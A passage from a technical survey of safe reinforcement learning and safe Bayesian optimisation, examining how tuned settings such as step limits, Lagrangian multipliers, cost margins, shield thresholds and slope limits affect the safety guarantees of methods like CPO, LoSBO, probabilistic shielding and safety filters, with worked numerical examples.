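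Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use β. They generate many random functions that fit the data and take the highest and lowest values at each input as the interval. In an example with 1,000 inputs, classical theory required 21,338 functions. A newer method, which first draws some functions and then counts how many touch the edges of the interval, needed 674 for the final interval and 1,877 in total. Because the functions need not be smooth, the intervals can also cover discontinuous scores.

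The guarantee assumes that the real score function comes from the same distribution as the random ones, much as in the 2025 method for estimating the norm. It also applies to each trial separately. The experiments allow a failure probability of 0.1 per trial. For the 20 trials on a real pendulum, the union bound gives a total of 2, which exceeds 1 and so provides no guarantee for the whole run. Keeping the risk for all 20 trials to 5% with the same bound would require 0.0025 per trial. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee, by comparison, covers every policy used during learning.

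None of the 20 trials on the pendulum or the 30 on a synthetic function was unsafe. But 50 safe trials are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% per trial, and the synthetic function was drawn from the distribution that the algorithm assumed. For the pendulum, Tokmak and colleagues chose the distribution themselves, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the random coefficients and a length scale of 0.01. A user of the method has to choose these numbers too, and they leave the effect of a wrong choice to future work.

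Fiedler and colleagues respond to the same difficulty more radically, by removing β from the safety mechanism. They certify inputs as safe from a slope limit and a noise limit alone, so a badly chosen β can only slow the search.

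## Setting step sizes and cost limits in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy as a neural network with thousands of parameters or more. As with the simulated helicopter, ordinary counts of state-action pairs are useless, and most of the methods have no confidence multiplier. They improve the policy in many small updates, each using a fresh batch of runs to move the parameters towards higher return and, in a constrained problem, lower cost. Safety then depends on how far one update may move the policy and how heavily the algorithm weighs cost against reward. There are theoretical results relevant to both numbers, and practitioners tune both.

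### Why a small update can be unsafe

Each update uses runs of the current policy to predict how a new policy will perform. The prediction is based on advantages. An action's advantage is the extra return (or cost) from taking that action once and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The difference in expected return between the two policies is exactly 1/(1−γ) times the new policy's average advantage over the states the new policy visits. Because the data come from the current policy, the algorithm averages over the states that policy visits instead. The resulting estimate, called the surrogate, is accurate only while the two policies stay close.

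Suppose the grid robot's current policy goes up from the start and then right along the top edge, so it rarely comes near the pit in the bottom-right cell. In the start cell, requesting "right" instead of "up" adds almost no cost, because the calculation assumes that the robot then returns to the current policy and goes up. The same holds in the next cell along. An update that makes "right" more likely everywhere in the bottom row leads the robot into the pit, even though the change looks harmless in each cell separately. The last move does have a high cost advantage, but the data include very few visits to the cell where it happens.

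Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, bound this error by comparing the two policies step by step. Suppose the policies choose different actions with probability α at each step. The surrogate accounts correctly for the first difference, so its error comes from runs with two or more. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least two differences is 26% when α is 1%, and about 0.5% when α is 0.1%. The error shrinks roughly with the square of α, while the benefit of an update shrinks only in proportion to α, so a small enough step in a direction that improves the surrogate always improves the policy.

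### The tuned step in trust region policy optimisation

The theorem turns this into a penalty:

true return ≥ surrogate return − (4εγ/(1−γ)²) · α².

Here α is the largest difference between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest advantage of any action in any state. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update never makes the policy worse, provided the advantages are known exactly.

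At γ = 0.99 the penalty is 39,600εα². The predicted gain from an update is at most 2αε/(1−γ), or 200αε, so it can exceed the penalty only if α is below about 0.5%. To meet this condition, even an update in the best possible direction can change the robot's choice of action no more than about once in 200 steps. Schulman and colleagues write that this penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps".

The practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a limit on how far each update may move the policy. It measures this distance by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as their action probabilities diverge. The limit was 0.01 in all the paper's experiments, which allows an average difference in action choice of up to 7%. TRPO averages the divergence over states, whereas the theorem uses the largest value in any state, so a policy may change greatly in a rarely visited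 state and still satisfy the limit. TRPO also ignores the error in the estimated advantages.

TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. The natural policy gradient uses a fixed penalty instead of TRPO's limit on KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues tried step sizes for it in factors of three and kept the best, but it never found a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. A limit on KL divergence, like SPIBB's count threshold, does not depend on the scale of the rewards, whereas a penalty does. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) adds that a single penalty may not suit even one problem from start to finish, because the problem's characteristics change as the agent learns.

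TRPO has no safety constraint, so a bad step only lowers return. Replacing the theoretical step size with a tuned one is more serious when the bound concerns cost.

### The worst case in constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the argument to expected cost. Their algorithm, CPO, maximises the surrogate return at each update under two conditions: the surrogate cost must stay below the cost limit, and the KL divergence must stay below a step limit. They prove that

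expected cost of the new policy ≤ cost limit + √(2 · KL limit) · γε / (1−γ)².

In this formula, ε is the largest expected cost advantage, which is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected cost in any one state. The paper's δ is the KL limit, not the failure probability. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from adding up advantages along a run, and the other from the shift in which states the robot visits. The bound applies separately to each update, so violations do not accumulate over training.

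With γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01, the overshoot is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400 times ε. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the overshoot to about 5,600 times ε. Their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

The usual cost limit in Safety Gymnasium, the standard benchmark for these methods, is 25. At γ = 0.99, the worst-case overshoot stays below 25 only if ε is under 0.018. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous once ε reaches 0.054, which happens if an update raises expected future cost by that much in even one state.

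The comparison makes the theorem look slightly worse than it is, because ε also shrinks as the step does. But ε is a maximum over all states and the KL limit applies to an average, so a small limit does not guarantee a small ε. With ε held at 0.1, limiting the overshoot to 2.5 would require a KL limit of about 0.000003, about 3,000 times smaller than the tuned value.

Achiam and colleagues derive an update that would satisfy the constraint every time, but reject it because its steps are too small. The algorithm they implement also departs from the bounded version. It linearises return and cost, estimates both from samples, and may still "take a bad step", after which a recovery update reduces cost and ignores reward. Safety also depends on other tuned numbers, including one that controls how far ahead the cost estimates look. With no discounting there, the algorithm overestimated the cost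 gradient and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues chose 0.5 for the more complex robots after trying three values.

In simulations with 5 or 10 random seeds per task, CPO held average cost close to the limit, and almost exactly at it in the two simplest tasks. But average cost doesn't show how high costs were in the worst episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that when CPO was training on a simulated car, its average cost per episode was about 17, but a tenth of episodes had a cost of 53 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 73. For a learner with no constraint, the average was 20 and the corresponding thresholds were 52 and 68, so CPO had hardly changed the bad episodes.

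### Learning the price of a violation

Lagrangian methods take a different route. They subtract from the return a multiplier λ times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, and train on the result as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". After each policy update the algorithm adjusts it:

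new λ = λ + learning rate × (measured cost − cost limit), or 0 if that is negative.

Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's cost is 45 and λ starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, λ rises by 0.2 per update. If the cost starts to fall only when λ reaches 2, the policy exceeds the limit for ten updates first. When the cost falls to 25, λ stops rising, but it does not decrease until the cost is below the limit, so the policy tends to become too cautious. Then λ decreases and the cost rises again.

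The convergence results do not rule out constraint violations during training. Borkar proved in 2005 that the multiplier reaches its optimal value if the policy learns on a much faster timescale than the multiplier does, as recounted in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025). A later result shows that solving the problem through the multiplier gives, in principle, the same optimum as solving the constrained problem directly. Both results concern the end of training. Achiam and colleagues point out that only the policy at convergence has to satisfy the constraint, and Borkar's proof does not limit how many unsafe policies come before it. A multiplier that reacts slowly enough to meet the proof's condition also leaves the cost limit violated for longer.

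PPO, a simpler successor to TRPO and a common base for Lagrangian methods, clips the training objective so that large policy changes bring no further benefit. *Mirror Learning* (2022) notes that clipping does not limit the size of the update, measured either by KL divergence or by the ratio of action probabilities. Without such a limit, neither the TRPO bound nor the CPO bound gives even a loose numerical guarantee.

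A multiplier is therefore a weak safeguard for training on a physical machine, where each fall does damage. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) hands control to a separate recovery policy whenever a walking robot leaves a region the designer has marked as safe. In simulation, this reduced falls during training by factors of 21 to 255 compared with PPO. The size of the region also has to be set for each robot.

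### How sensitive the multiplier is

Achiam and colleagues tested fixed multipliers on a four-legged robot that earns reward for running in a circle but must stay within a narrow strip. With a multiplier of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, while with 5 it incurred none but never learned to earn any reward. They also compared learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for an adjustable multiplier and reported results for 0.01, which did better. The cost still spiked around update 350, when the robot learned to run, because the multiplier had settled at a value suited to a robot that could not yet run. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their return.

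Spoor and colleagues trained policies on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, using a wide range of fixed multipliers and 10 seeds for each, and plotted return and cost against the multiplier. The best value differed from task to task. Raising the multiplier above that value reduced return, while lowering it broke the cost limit. They found no general intuition for where to start. By the end of training, automatic adjustment matched the best fixed value on two tasks and beat it on the other two, although it often oscillated before then.

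One remedy for the oscillation comes from control engineering. The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated violation, so Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising. They report less overshoot and more robustness to settings. Later evidence is mixed. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the PID method shifts the stability problem to its three new coefficients and does not consistently beat the ordinary update. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between the PID method and the ordinary update "even after significant tuning efforts". *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the approach with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation,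 so far only in simulation.

A cap on the multiplier can also determine whether a policy is safe, though it doesn't look like a safety setting. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that, for a fixed policy, the mathematically exact multiplier is zero if the cost is below the limit and at its cap if the cost is above. They change the objective so that the best multiplier varies smoothly, and their policies met the average cost limit in all six test settings.

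*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cap on the multiplier by sweeping values from 0.3 to 1,000 and choosing the largest one up to which return stays above 75% of its unpenalized value. This gave caps of 1, 10 or 30 depending on the task. The rule is based only on return, so it cannot show whether a multiplier at the cap is high enough to enforce the cost limit. The cap also serves as the multiplier's learning rate, so a cap of 30 makes the multiplier change 30 times as fast as a cap of 1. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at less than half the cap, which suggests that the cap seldom constrained it there.

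### Choosing how much of each update goes to safety

A cost limit of zero is difficult for both families of methods. The measured cost is never below the limit, so a Lagrangian multiplier can never fall, and its starting value matters a great deal. CPO rarely finds a policy with zero cost within one step, so it spends much of its training in the recovery phase, which ignores reward.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) replaces the recovery phase with a setting called the safety bias. Each update must achieve only this fixed fraction of the greatest cost reduction possible within the KL limit. If the current cost is 10 and the best reachable cost is 6, a safety bias of 0.75 requires a cost of at most 7. The rest of the permitted change can go to improving reward. *CSPO* (2026) uses a related fraction when the policy has exceeded the cost limit. It tries to shrink the violation by a set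 proportion, because removing it all in one update can be too aggressive when the gradient estimates are noisy.

Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their update reaches the lowest possible cost if the safety bias is above 0. If the bias is also below 1, the update reaches the best return among the lowest-cost policies. The proof assumes finitely many states and an exact solution to each update. The working algorithm uses estimated gradients, but its guarantee that a sufficiently small step reduces cost assumes exact ones.

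In the experiments, the safety bias affected final safety, which it would not do if the first theorem described the working algorithm. Varying the bias from 0.6 to 0.9 traded reward against the share of violation-free episodes along a nearly straight line. Wagner and colleagues take the smoothness of this trade-off as a sign that the method is not very sensitive to the bias, and use 0.75 throughout. But a version with a different advantage estimator was less safe at 0.75 and needed 0.8 to match, so the value does not carry over between implementations.

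The table shows two of their seven tasks. The other methods use a cost limit of zero. "Safe reward" is the average return, counting every episode with a violation as zero.

| Method | Car Circle: safe reward | Car Circle: episodes with no violation | Point Goal: safe reward | Point Goal: episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO, safety bias 0.75 | 7.5 | 99% | 1.6 | 68% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.3 | 86% |
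| TRPO with a multiplier | 11 | 81% | 0.09 | 79% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 7.5 | 86% | 1.3 | 47% |

SB-TRPO offers the better compromise on both tasks, though the baselines ran at their library's default settings, which puts methods this sensitive to their settings at a disadvantage. On Point Goal, nearly a third of SB-TRPO's episodes still contain a violation, although the paper is about hard constraints. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this, attribute part of the gap to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend extra safeguards at deployment. They assume that training takes place where violations do no harm.

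They also raised the other methods' cost limit from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, the policies used up the extra allowance and became much less safe without a substantial gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly. Like δ, the cost limit is a stated number, so tuning it for reward changes what the user has agreed to accept.

### A humanoid, a drone and the conditions they break

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the gap between theorem and experiment more openly than most. At each update their algorithm, RSGF-RL, takes the direction closest to the reward gradient that still satisfies a condition designed to keep the next policy within its constraint. They prove that if the first policy is safe then, with high probability, no policy during training exceeds the limit by more than a margin

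c = b + ε + (√n · b′ + ε)² / (2m),

where n is the number of policy parameters, b and b′ are the biases in the estimated cost and in each component of its gradient, ε is the sampling error, and m combines the algorithm's settings with a smoothness constant. Sampling more runs reduces ε but not the biases.

Neither part is small for a neural network. With 10,000 parameters, costs and gradient components of at most 1, ε = 0.1, and a 5% chance of failure over 1,000 updates, the theorem requires about 2,300 runs per update to estimate the cost and 41 million to estimate its gradient. At ten seconds a run, that is 13 years of simulated time for each update. A bias of only 0.01 in each gradient component, with m = 1, adds 0.6 to the margin. If the constraint is a 5% limit on the chance of collision, that addition alone is more than ten times the limit.

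Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments do not meet the conditions on the number of runs or on the step size. Their estimates come from PPO and learned value networks, whose biases they cannot bound tightly. The policies also sample actions from normal distributions, which are unbounded, although the theorem needs bounded quantities. Truncating the distributions far from the mean would fix this. In the crawling task, the height limit tightens during training, while the theorem assumes a fixed constraint. Mestres and colleagues describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety they measured.

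RSGF-RL's measured safety was good. Policies trained in simulation ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone with no further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that flew at it. In simulation, with five seeds per task, the humanoid learned to squat and crawl within its height limits, while plain PPO did not. On the squatting task, RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and got more reward, and it was safer than PPO with a multiplier, with similar reward. PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task. RSGF-RL's settings "required little tuning" on the drone.

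This is good evidence that the algorithm is easier to tune than a penalty. It is a weak test of the theorem, which would allow far worse behaviour than anyone saw, much as SPIBB's certified loss did on the grid.

### Aiming below the limit

A common response is to train against a stricter limit than the real one, such as 20 when the real limit is 25. Mestres and colleagues note that tightening the constraint by c gives exact satisfaction with high probability. That margin has a justification, but as the figures above show, it may leave no policy that meets the tighter limit. Most margins in use are smaller and come from experience, so it may be unclear what error each one covers.

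Sampling error is the easiest source of error to cover with a margin. If cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 and the algorithm averages 50 episodes, the standard error is 2.8. A margin of 4.6 then covers the error in about 95% of averages, assuming they are roughly normal, and lowers the target from the limit of 25 to 20.4. This margin doesn't account for the next update, which may move the policy further than the surrogate predicts.

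Achiam and colleagues meant their margin to correct for that second error. They added to the cost a prediction of whether the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, so that the algorithm constrained an overestimate of the true cost. In their tests, this almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. But they weighted the added term at 1 in most tasks and 0.01 in another, so the size of the margin was again tuned.

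Other margins turn a limit on average cost into a limit on how often an episode's cost exceeds a ceiling. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, under which the chance that a cost lies k standard deviations or more above its mean is at most 1/(1+k²), whatever the distribution. To keep that chance at 5%, k must be 4.36. With a ceiling of 25 per episode and a standard deviation of 5, the average cost has to be below 3.2. Assuming a normal distribution would allow 16.8, but that assumption is risky given the heavy tails in the car experiment above. The method still has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from samples. Since it builds on CPO, its worst case during training presumably also depends on the step size.

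Mestres and colleagues had to make the same conversion. They wanted to limit the chance of any unsafe step in an episode, but training on that directly tended to stall, so they limited the expected number of unsafe steps instead. Without discounting, this is a valid and stricter limit, by the same inequality that caps the grid robot's chance of entering the pit. With discounting, the limit must be tightened further to remain valid. Over 500 steps at γ = 0.99, an unsafe last step counts only 0.7% as much as an unsafe first step, and a 5% allowance guarantees only that the chance of an unsafe step is below 150%. Their correction divides the allowance by 30 at these values.

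A margin without such a derivation is a guess about how far a particular algorithm overshoots, and the results of Wagner and colleagues show how much that varies. They set the limit to zero, the widest possible margin, for every method. On Point Goal, if the real limit had been 25, CPO (average cost 9) and TRPO with a multiplier (17) would have met it, but PPO with a multiplier (42) and FOCOPS, a simplified relative of CPO (88), would not. A margin that worked for one algorithm on one task is therefore no evidence for another. Someone who chooses a limit of 20 because earlier runs with it stayed under 25 still needs new runs to check it, since the earlier ones influenced the choice.

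## Designs in which the tuned parameter cannot break safety

The confidence multiplier, the step size, the violation penalty and the margin below a cost limit each affect both performance and safety, so tuning one for performance also changes how safe the system is. An alternative is to split the algorithm into two components. The first rules out unsafe inputs or actions, using a few assumptions that an engineer can judge. The second contains the tuned parameter and chooses among the remaining options. A bad setting can then make the system slow or overly cautious, but not unsafe, as long as the first component's assumptions hold. The benefit depends on whether those assumptions are easier to get right than a parameter that affects safety directly.

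### A safe set without β

Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), which Fiedler and colleagues proposed in response to SafeOpt's failures, changes only SafeOpt's rule for the safe set. SafeOpt starts from the lower end of a confidence interval, whereas LoSBO starts from the measurement itself. After a trial at input x′ with measured score y, it adds every input x for which

y − E − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h.

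Here E is the largest possible measurement error, L is the steepest slope the score can have, d is the distance between the two inputs, and h is the minimum safe score. Inputs already in the safe set stay there.

The true score at x′ is at least y − E, because no error exceeds E. Moving from x′ to x lowers the score by at most L · d(x′, x). The true score at x is therefore at least y − E − L · d(x′, x), which the rule requires to be at least h. Since the engineers start from a safe input and each step adds only safe ones, every trial is safe. The result contains no δ, so it holds with certainty if E and L are valid.

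In the earlier one-gain controller example, h was 0, L was 1, and the engineers measured a score of 1.5 at a gain of 5. Suppose the measurement error never exceeds 0.2. The true score at 5 is then at least 1.3, and LoSBO can try any gain from 3.7 to 6.3. SafeOpt certified the same range with β = 2, but a far narrower one with the theoretical β. If the next trial, at 6.3, measures a score of 0.9, the safe set extends up to a gain of 7.0.

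LoSBO still fits a Gaussian process and uses β, but only to decide which gain between 3.7 and 6.3 to try next. A larger β favors gains whose performance is more uncertain over the one currently estimated to be best. The safety proof holds even if the user changes β during a run, refits the kernel, or uses a kernel that does not suit the function at all.

### What LoSBO gains and gives up

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO with β = 2 on the 100 random functions from their SafeOpt tests. No run was unsafe, and only 0.018% of runs never got started, compared with nearly a third for SafeOpt with the theoretical β. LoSBO covered 90.9% of the distance from the safety threshold to the best score. That was about eight percentage points more than SafeOpt with the theoretical β, and two more than SafeOpt with β = 2, which had some unsafe runs.

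The test conditions favored LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope limit from the test function itself, which is impossible with a real machine, and added 10%. They also started each run at an input whose score exceeded the threshold by at least E. They tested wrong kernels, and LoSBO stayed safe with the overly long length scale that had made SafeOpt unsafe. But no test used a wrong value for the slope limit or the noise.

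LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee that the search will eventually find the best input it can safely reach. The proof of that guarantee requires the Gaussian process to help define the safe set, and in LoSBO it does not. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some functions, although they found none in their experiments. They argue that a user who sees poor results can change β. Giving up the guarantee is a reasonable trade, since the user can notice a stalled search and correct it without an accident.

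Like SafeOpt, LoSBO searches a grid of inputs, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. But its safe set consists of a ball around each tried input, with radius (y − E − h)/L, so a variant called LoS-GP-UCB can search inside each ball with standard optimisation software. Fiedler and colleagues ran this variant on problems with up to ten parameters. On one-parameter problems, it did only slightly worse than LoSBO.

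### The two numbers that must be right

The noise limit is the easier of the two to misjudge without noticing. If the error in the gain example is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, a measurement is too high by more than 0.2 in 2.3% of trials, and the chance of at least one such measurement in 20 trials is 37%. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the score rarely falls as steeply as L allows. Setting E to 0.4 reduces the chance of exceeding the limit in 20 trials to about 0.06%. With normal noise, the guarantee therefore again has a small failure probability, which the user can calculate.

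Raising E can also prevent false alarms. A safe gain whose true score is just above 0 may produce a measurement below 0, which looks like a violation and may trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore used twice the true noise limit in their experiments. In the gain example, doubling E to 0.4 narrows the first safe set to gains from 3.9 to 6.1.

The slope limit L matters more. If the true slope can reach 2 and the user sets L to 1, the score at a gain of 6.3 may be as low as −1.3, and LoSBO may try that gain in its second trial. Stenger and colleagues note that finding a valid limit in practice is not trivial. The user can't measure the slope on the machine beforehand, because the trials needed to measure it must also be safe. Fiedler and colleagues suggest using physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations to set the limit.

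Bounding the slope is still easier than bounding the RKHS norm. SafeOpt already needs a slope limit, so LoSBO drops the norm and the kernel from the safety assumptions and adds only a stronger assumption about noise. Engineers can also reason about a slope more directly. For example, people who tune steering can say, at least roughly, how much worse it can get if a gain is raised by 0.1.

A cliff in the score makes the norm very large, and it would do the same to a slope limit for the whole range. But the proof also works if L is valid only where the score is safe. Between the tried input and a new one, the limit applies as long as the score stays above h, so the score can't fall to h sooner than the rule assumes. In the earlier system, the state is multiplied by a number a at each of 100,000 steps. Suppose the system is safe if the state ends no larger than it began. Between a = 0.9999 and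 a = 1.0001, the steepest slope is about 2.2 billion, so with a limit for that whole range, the first step from 0.9999 could be no longer than half a billionth. Between 0.9999 and the edge of safety at 1, the steepest slope is 100,000, so with a limit for the safe part, the first step can cover a tenth of the distance to the edge.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several safety constraints and uses it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car, with one lap of a test track per trial. Each constraint has its own slope limit and noise limit, and a setting must satisfy every constraint. In simulation, the algorithm did about as well as a multi-constraint version of SafeOpt. On the real car, it improved the controller without the car leaving the track or violating any other constraint. Menn and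 colleagues accept that nobody can prove the assumed limits hold, and ask only that practitioners can judge whether they are realistic. They suggest estimating the slope from a sensitivity analysis or from simulation data, but an estimate is a valid limit only if the real car is no more sensitive than the simulated one.

Code that follows the paper's printed formula for the safe set would be wrong, because the formula applies the latest measurement to every input in the safe set instead of only the input where it was taken. In the gain example, the measurement of 0.9 at a gain of 6.3 would then extend the safe set at both ends, down to a gain of 3.0. The nearest trial, at a gain of 5, allows a score as low as −0.7 at 3.0. The paper's proof uses the correct formula.

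### A shield built from recorded data

SPIBB compares a new policy only with the baseline. If a robot following the baseline falls into a pit in 30% of its runs, a policy that falls in 29% may count as a safe improvement. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* and add a shield, which removes actions that carry too much risk of reaching an unsafe state. They build the shield from the same recorded data that SPIBB uses.

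They first replace each estimated transition probability with an interval. Hoeffding's inequality gives its half-width:

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ),

where N is the number of visits to the state-action pair and δ_T is the permitted failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions. The grid has about 400 possible transitions, so with an overall failure probability of 0.1, η is 0.47 after 20 visits, 0.21 after 100 and 0.07 after 1,000.

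For each state-action pair, the shield then picks the probabilities within the intervals that make failure most likely. With these, it calculates the chance of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state if the agent acts as safely as possible after that action. The shield allows an action if the worst-case chance of failure is below a threshold θ.

Suppose the robot is in the cell to the left of the pit and θ is 0.2. Requesting "up" has a 10% chance of making the robot slip into the pit. After 100 visits, the shield must allow for a chance as high as 31%, so it blocks the action. After 1,000 visits, it must allow for only 17%, so it permits the action if the later risk is small.

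To combine the shield with SPIBB, Galesloot and colleagues first correct the baseline by removing the blocked actions and dividing their probability equally among the others. In the earlier four-action example, blocking the last action raises the other three probabilities from 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.167, 0.467 and 0.367. SPIBB then improves on this corrected baseline, using only actions that the shield allows. The final policy therefore never takes a blocked action, whatever count threshold N∧ the user chooses, even zero.

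Using the corrected baseline weakens SPIBB's own guarantee, which now compares the new policy with a baseline that may earn less than the original. SPIBB's theorem also assumes that the baseline collected the data, which the corrected baseline did not. The corrected baseline may take a rarely seen action more often than the original would, as with the first action in the example.

### Four benchmarks and a second tuned number

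Galesloot and colleagues compared the shielded and unshielded algorithms on four problems, with 1,000 repetitions for each data set size. In all four, unsafe states are the only ones with negative rewards, so a negative return means that the policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state.

| Benchmark | States | N∧ | θ | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments with traps | 50 | 3 | 0.2 | Average return slightly below zero on small data sets, but better than without the shield |
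| Wet Chicken | 26 | 7 | 0.2 | Average return above zero |
| Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes | 64 | 3 | 0.2 | Almost no policies with a negative return at any data set size |
| Pac-Man with two ghosts | 117,649 | 3 | 0.01 | Worst 1% of policies beat the unshielded average at every data set size |

The shield helped most with little data, and with plenty of data the two versions' returns usually converged. This is good evidence that the shield prevents the bad policies that a low count threshold allows, but weaker evidence about θ, because the experiments measure returns rather than how often a policy enters an unsafe state. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and falling into a hole gives −1, a policy that falls into a hole in 40% of its runs and reaches the goal in the rest still has a positive average return.

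The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that passes the threshold, which is often false when there is little data. In the cell next to the pit, the safest action is "left", which still has a 5% chance of slipping into the pit. At θ = 0.2, it needs about 200 visits to pass. In states where no action passes, Galesloot and colleagues allow the safest action and any other whose worst-case risk is within a tolerance κ of the safest action's. The guarantee does not cover these states, and κ is also tuned. For Wet Chicken, the main text gives κ as 0.05 and the appendix gives 0.5. At 0.5, the shield could allow an action with a worst-case risk of 90% alongside one with 40%.

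θ should be a stated number, because it expresses how much risk the user accepts. But Galesloot and colleagues chose a value that worked well on small data sets and kept it for all sizes. As the data grow, the intervals shrink and more actions pass the same threshold, so the corrected baseline gets worse in some benchmarks. A user who sets θ by the acceptable risk may find that no action passes until there are hundreds of visits per pair, which is a more honest result than a low θ that κ overrides.

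### What the shield takes for granted

The user has to supply the unsafe states and the transition graph, which lists the possible next states after each action. The graph lets the shield guard against rare accidents that never occur in the data, which low count thresholds failed to do. If the graph lists an accident as possible, the shield still allows for a probability of up to about 47% after 20 harmless visits and blocks the action. If the graph omits the accident, the shield sets its probability to exactly zero, and more data cannot change that. The user therefore has to list every kind of accident, but no longer has to guess how many visits would reveal a rare one.

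The intervals are also slightly less reliable than the formula implies, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to observed frequencies, whereas Galesloot and colleagues centre their intervals on an estimate that includes a prior guess. With few visits, an error in that guess can use up part of the interval's margin.

The larger gap is that risk can build up during a run. The shield checks each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the learned policy may not. Suppose a robot can take up to ten shortcuts, each with a 10% chance of destroying it, and could proceed safely after surviving any of them. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows every shortcut. A policy that takes all ten destroys the robot in 65% of runs, yet still meets the paper's definition of "θ-safe".

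Galesloot and colleagues state that they ignore past risk to keep the calculation tractable. The shield therefore limits only the risk of each decision, and a user who wants a limit for the whole run has to calculate the final policy's worst-case risk. The interval model allows this with one more worst-case calculation, in which the policy is held fixed.

### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

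A safety filter checks each action just before the agent executes it, both during training and afterwards, and replaces it if necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that an ideal filter does not reduce the final return. This result addresses the common objection that a filter's interventions hinder learning and reduce the final return.

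The proof uses the largest set of states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in this set. A perfect filter passes safe actions unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

We can then treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent may request any action, but only safe actions are executed, and every safe action remains available. The highest return the agent can achieve with the filter therefore equals that of the best policy that never fails. An ordinary learning algorithm that converges without a filter also converges with one, under the same conditions on step sizes and exploration. A badly chosen learning rate may produce a poor policy, but it can't cause a failure.

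The assumptions rule out the grid with the pit, where slips make some risk unavoidable. The goal is the only safe state there, and the theorem requires training to start in a safe state. The result suits machines whose disturbances have a known maximum size, such as a car that can always stop within a certain distance.

A real filter can fall short in two ways. It may be too strict, like one that always brakes, which lowers performance but not safety, or it may let an unsafe action through. Oh and colleagues built one filter of each kind for a simulated car and trained the same learning algorithm with each.

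The first simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepts the action if the simulated car stops without a collision. The fallback policy is a neural network, but training it badly only makes the filter reject more actions, because more simulated stops fail. There were no violations in five runs on each of two tasks, a total of 1.25 million training steps. Returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered algorithm and of CPO, and were much higher on the circle-driving task.

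This filter's safety depends on the accuracy of its simulator. In the experiment, the car drove in the same simulator that the filter used. On a real car, if the simulator overestimated how well the brakes work, the filter would accept actions that lead to a crash, however well the engineers had tuned everything else.

The second filter uses a neural network to predict whether a state is safe and compares the output with a threshold. It had fewer violations than the unfiltered algorithm or CPO, but not zero. The threshold was chosen from a range of values for high return and few violations, and was 0.4 for one task and 0.1 for the other. The filter therefore has the original tuning problem, including the need to cause violations to find the right value.

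Either way, the filter has to stay on after training. A policy trained behind a filter never encounters the consequences of unsafe actions, so it may request them often. Oh and colleagues recommend deploying the policy and its filter together.

### Filters that learn their own margin

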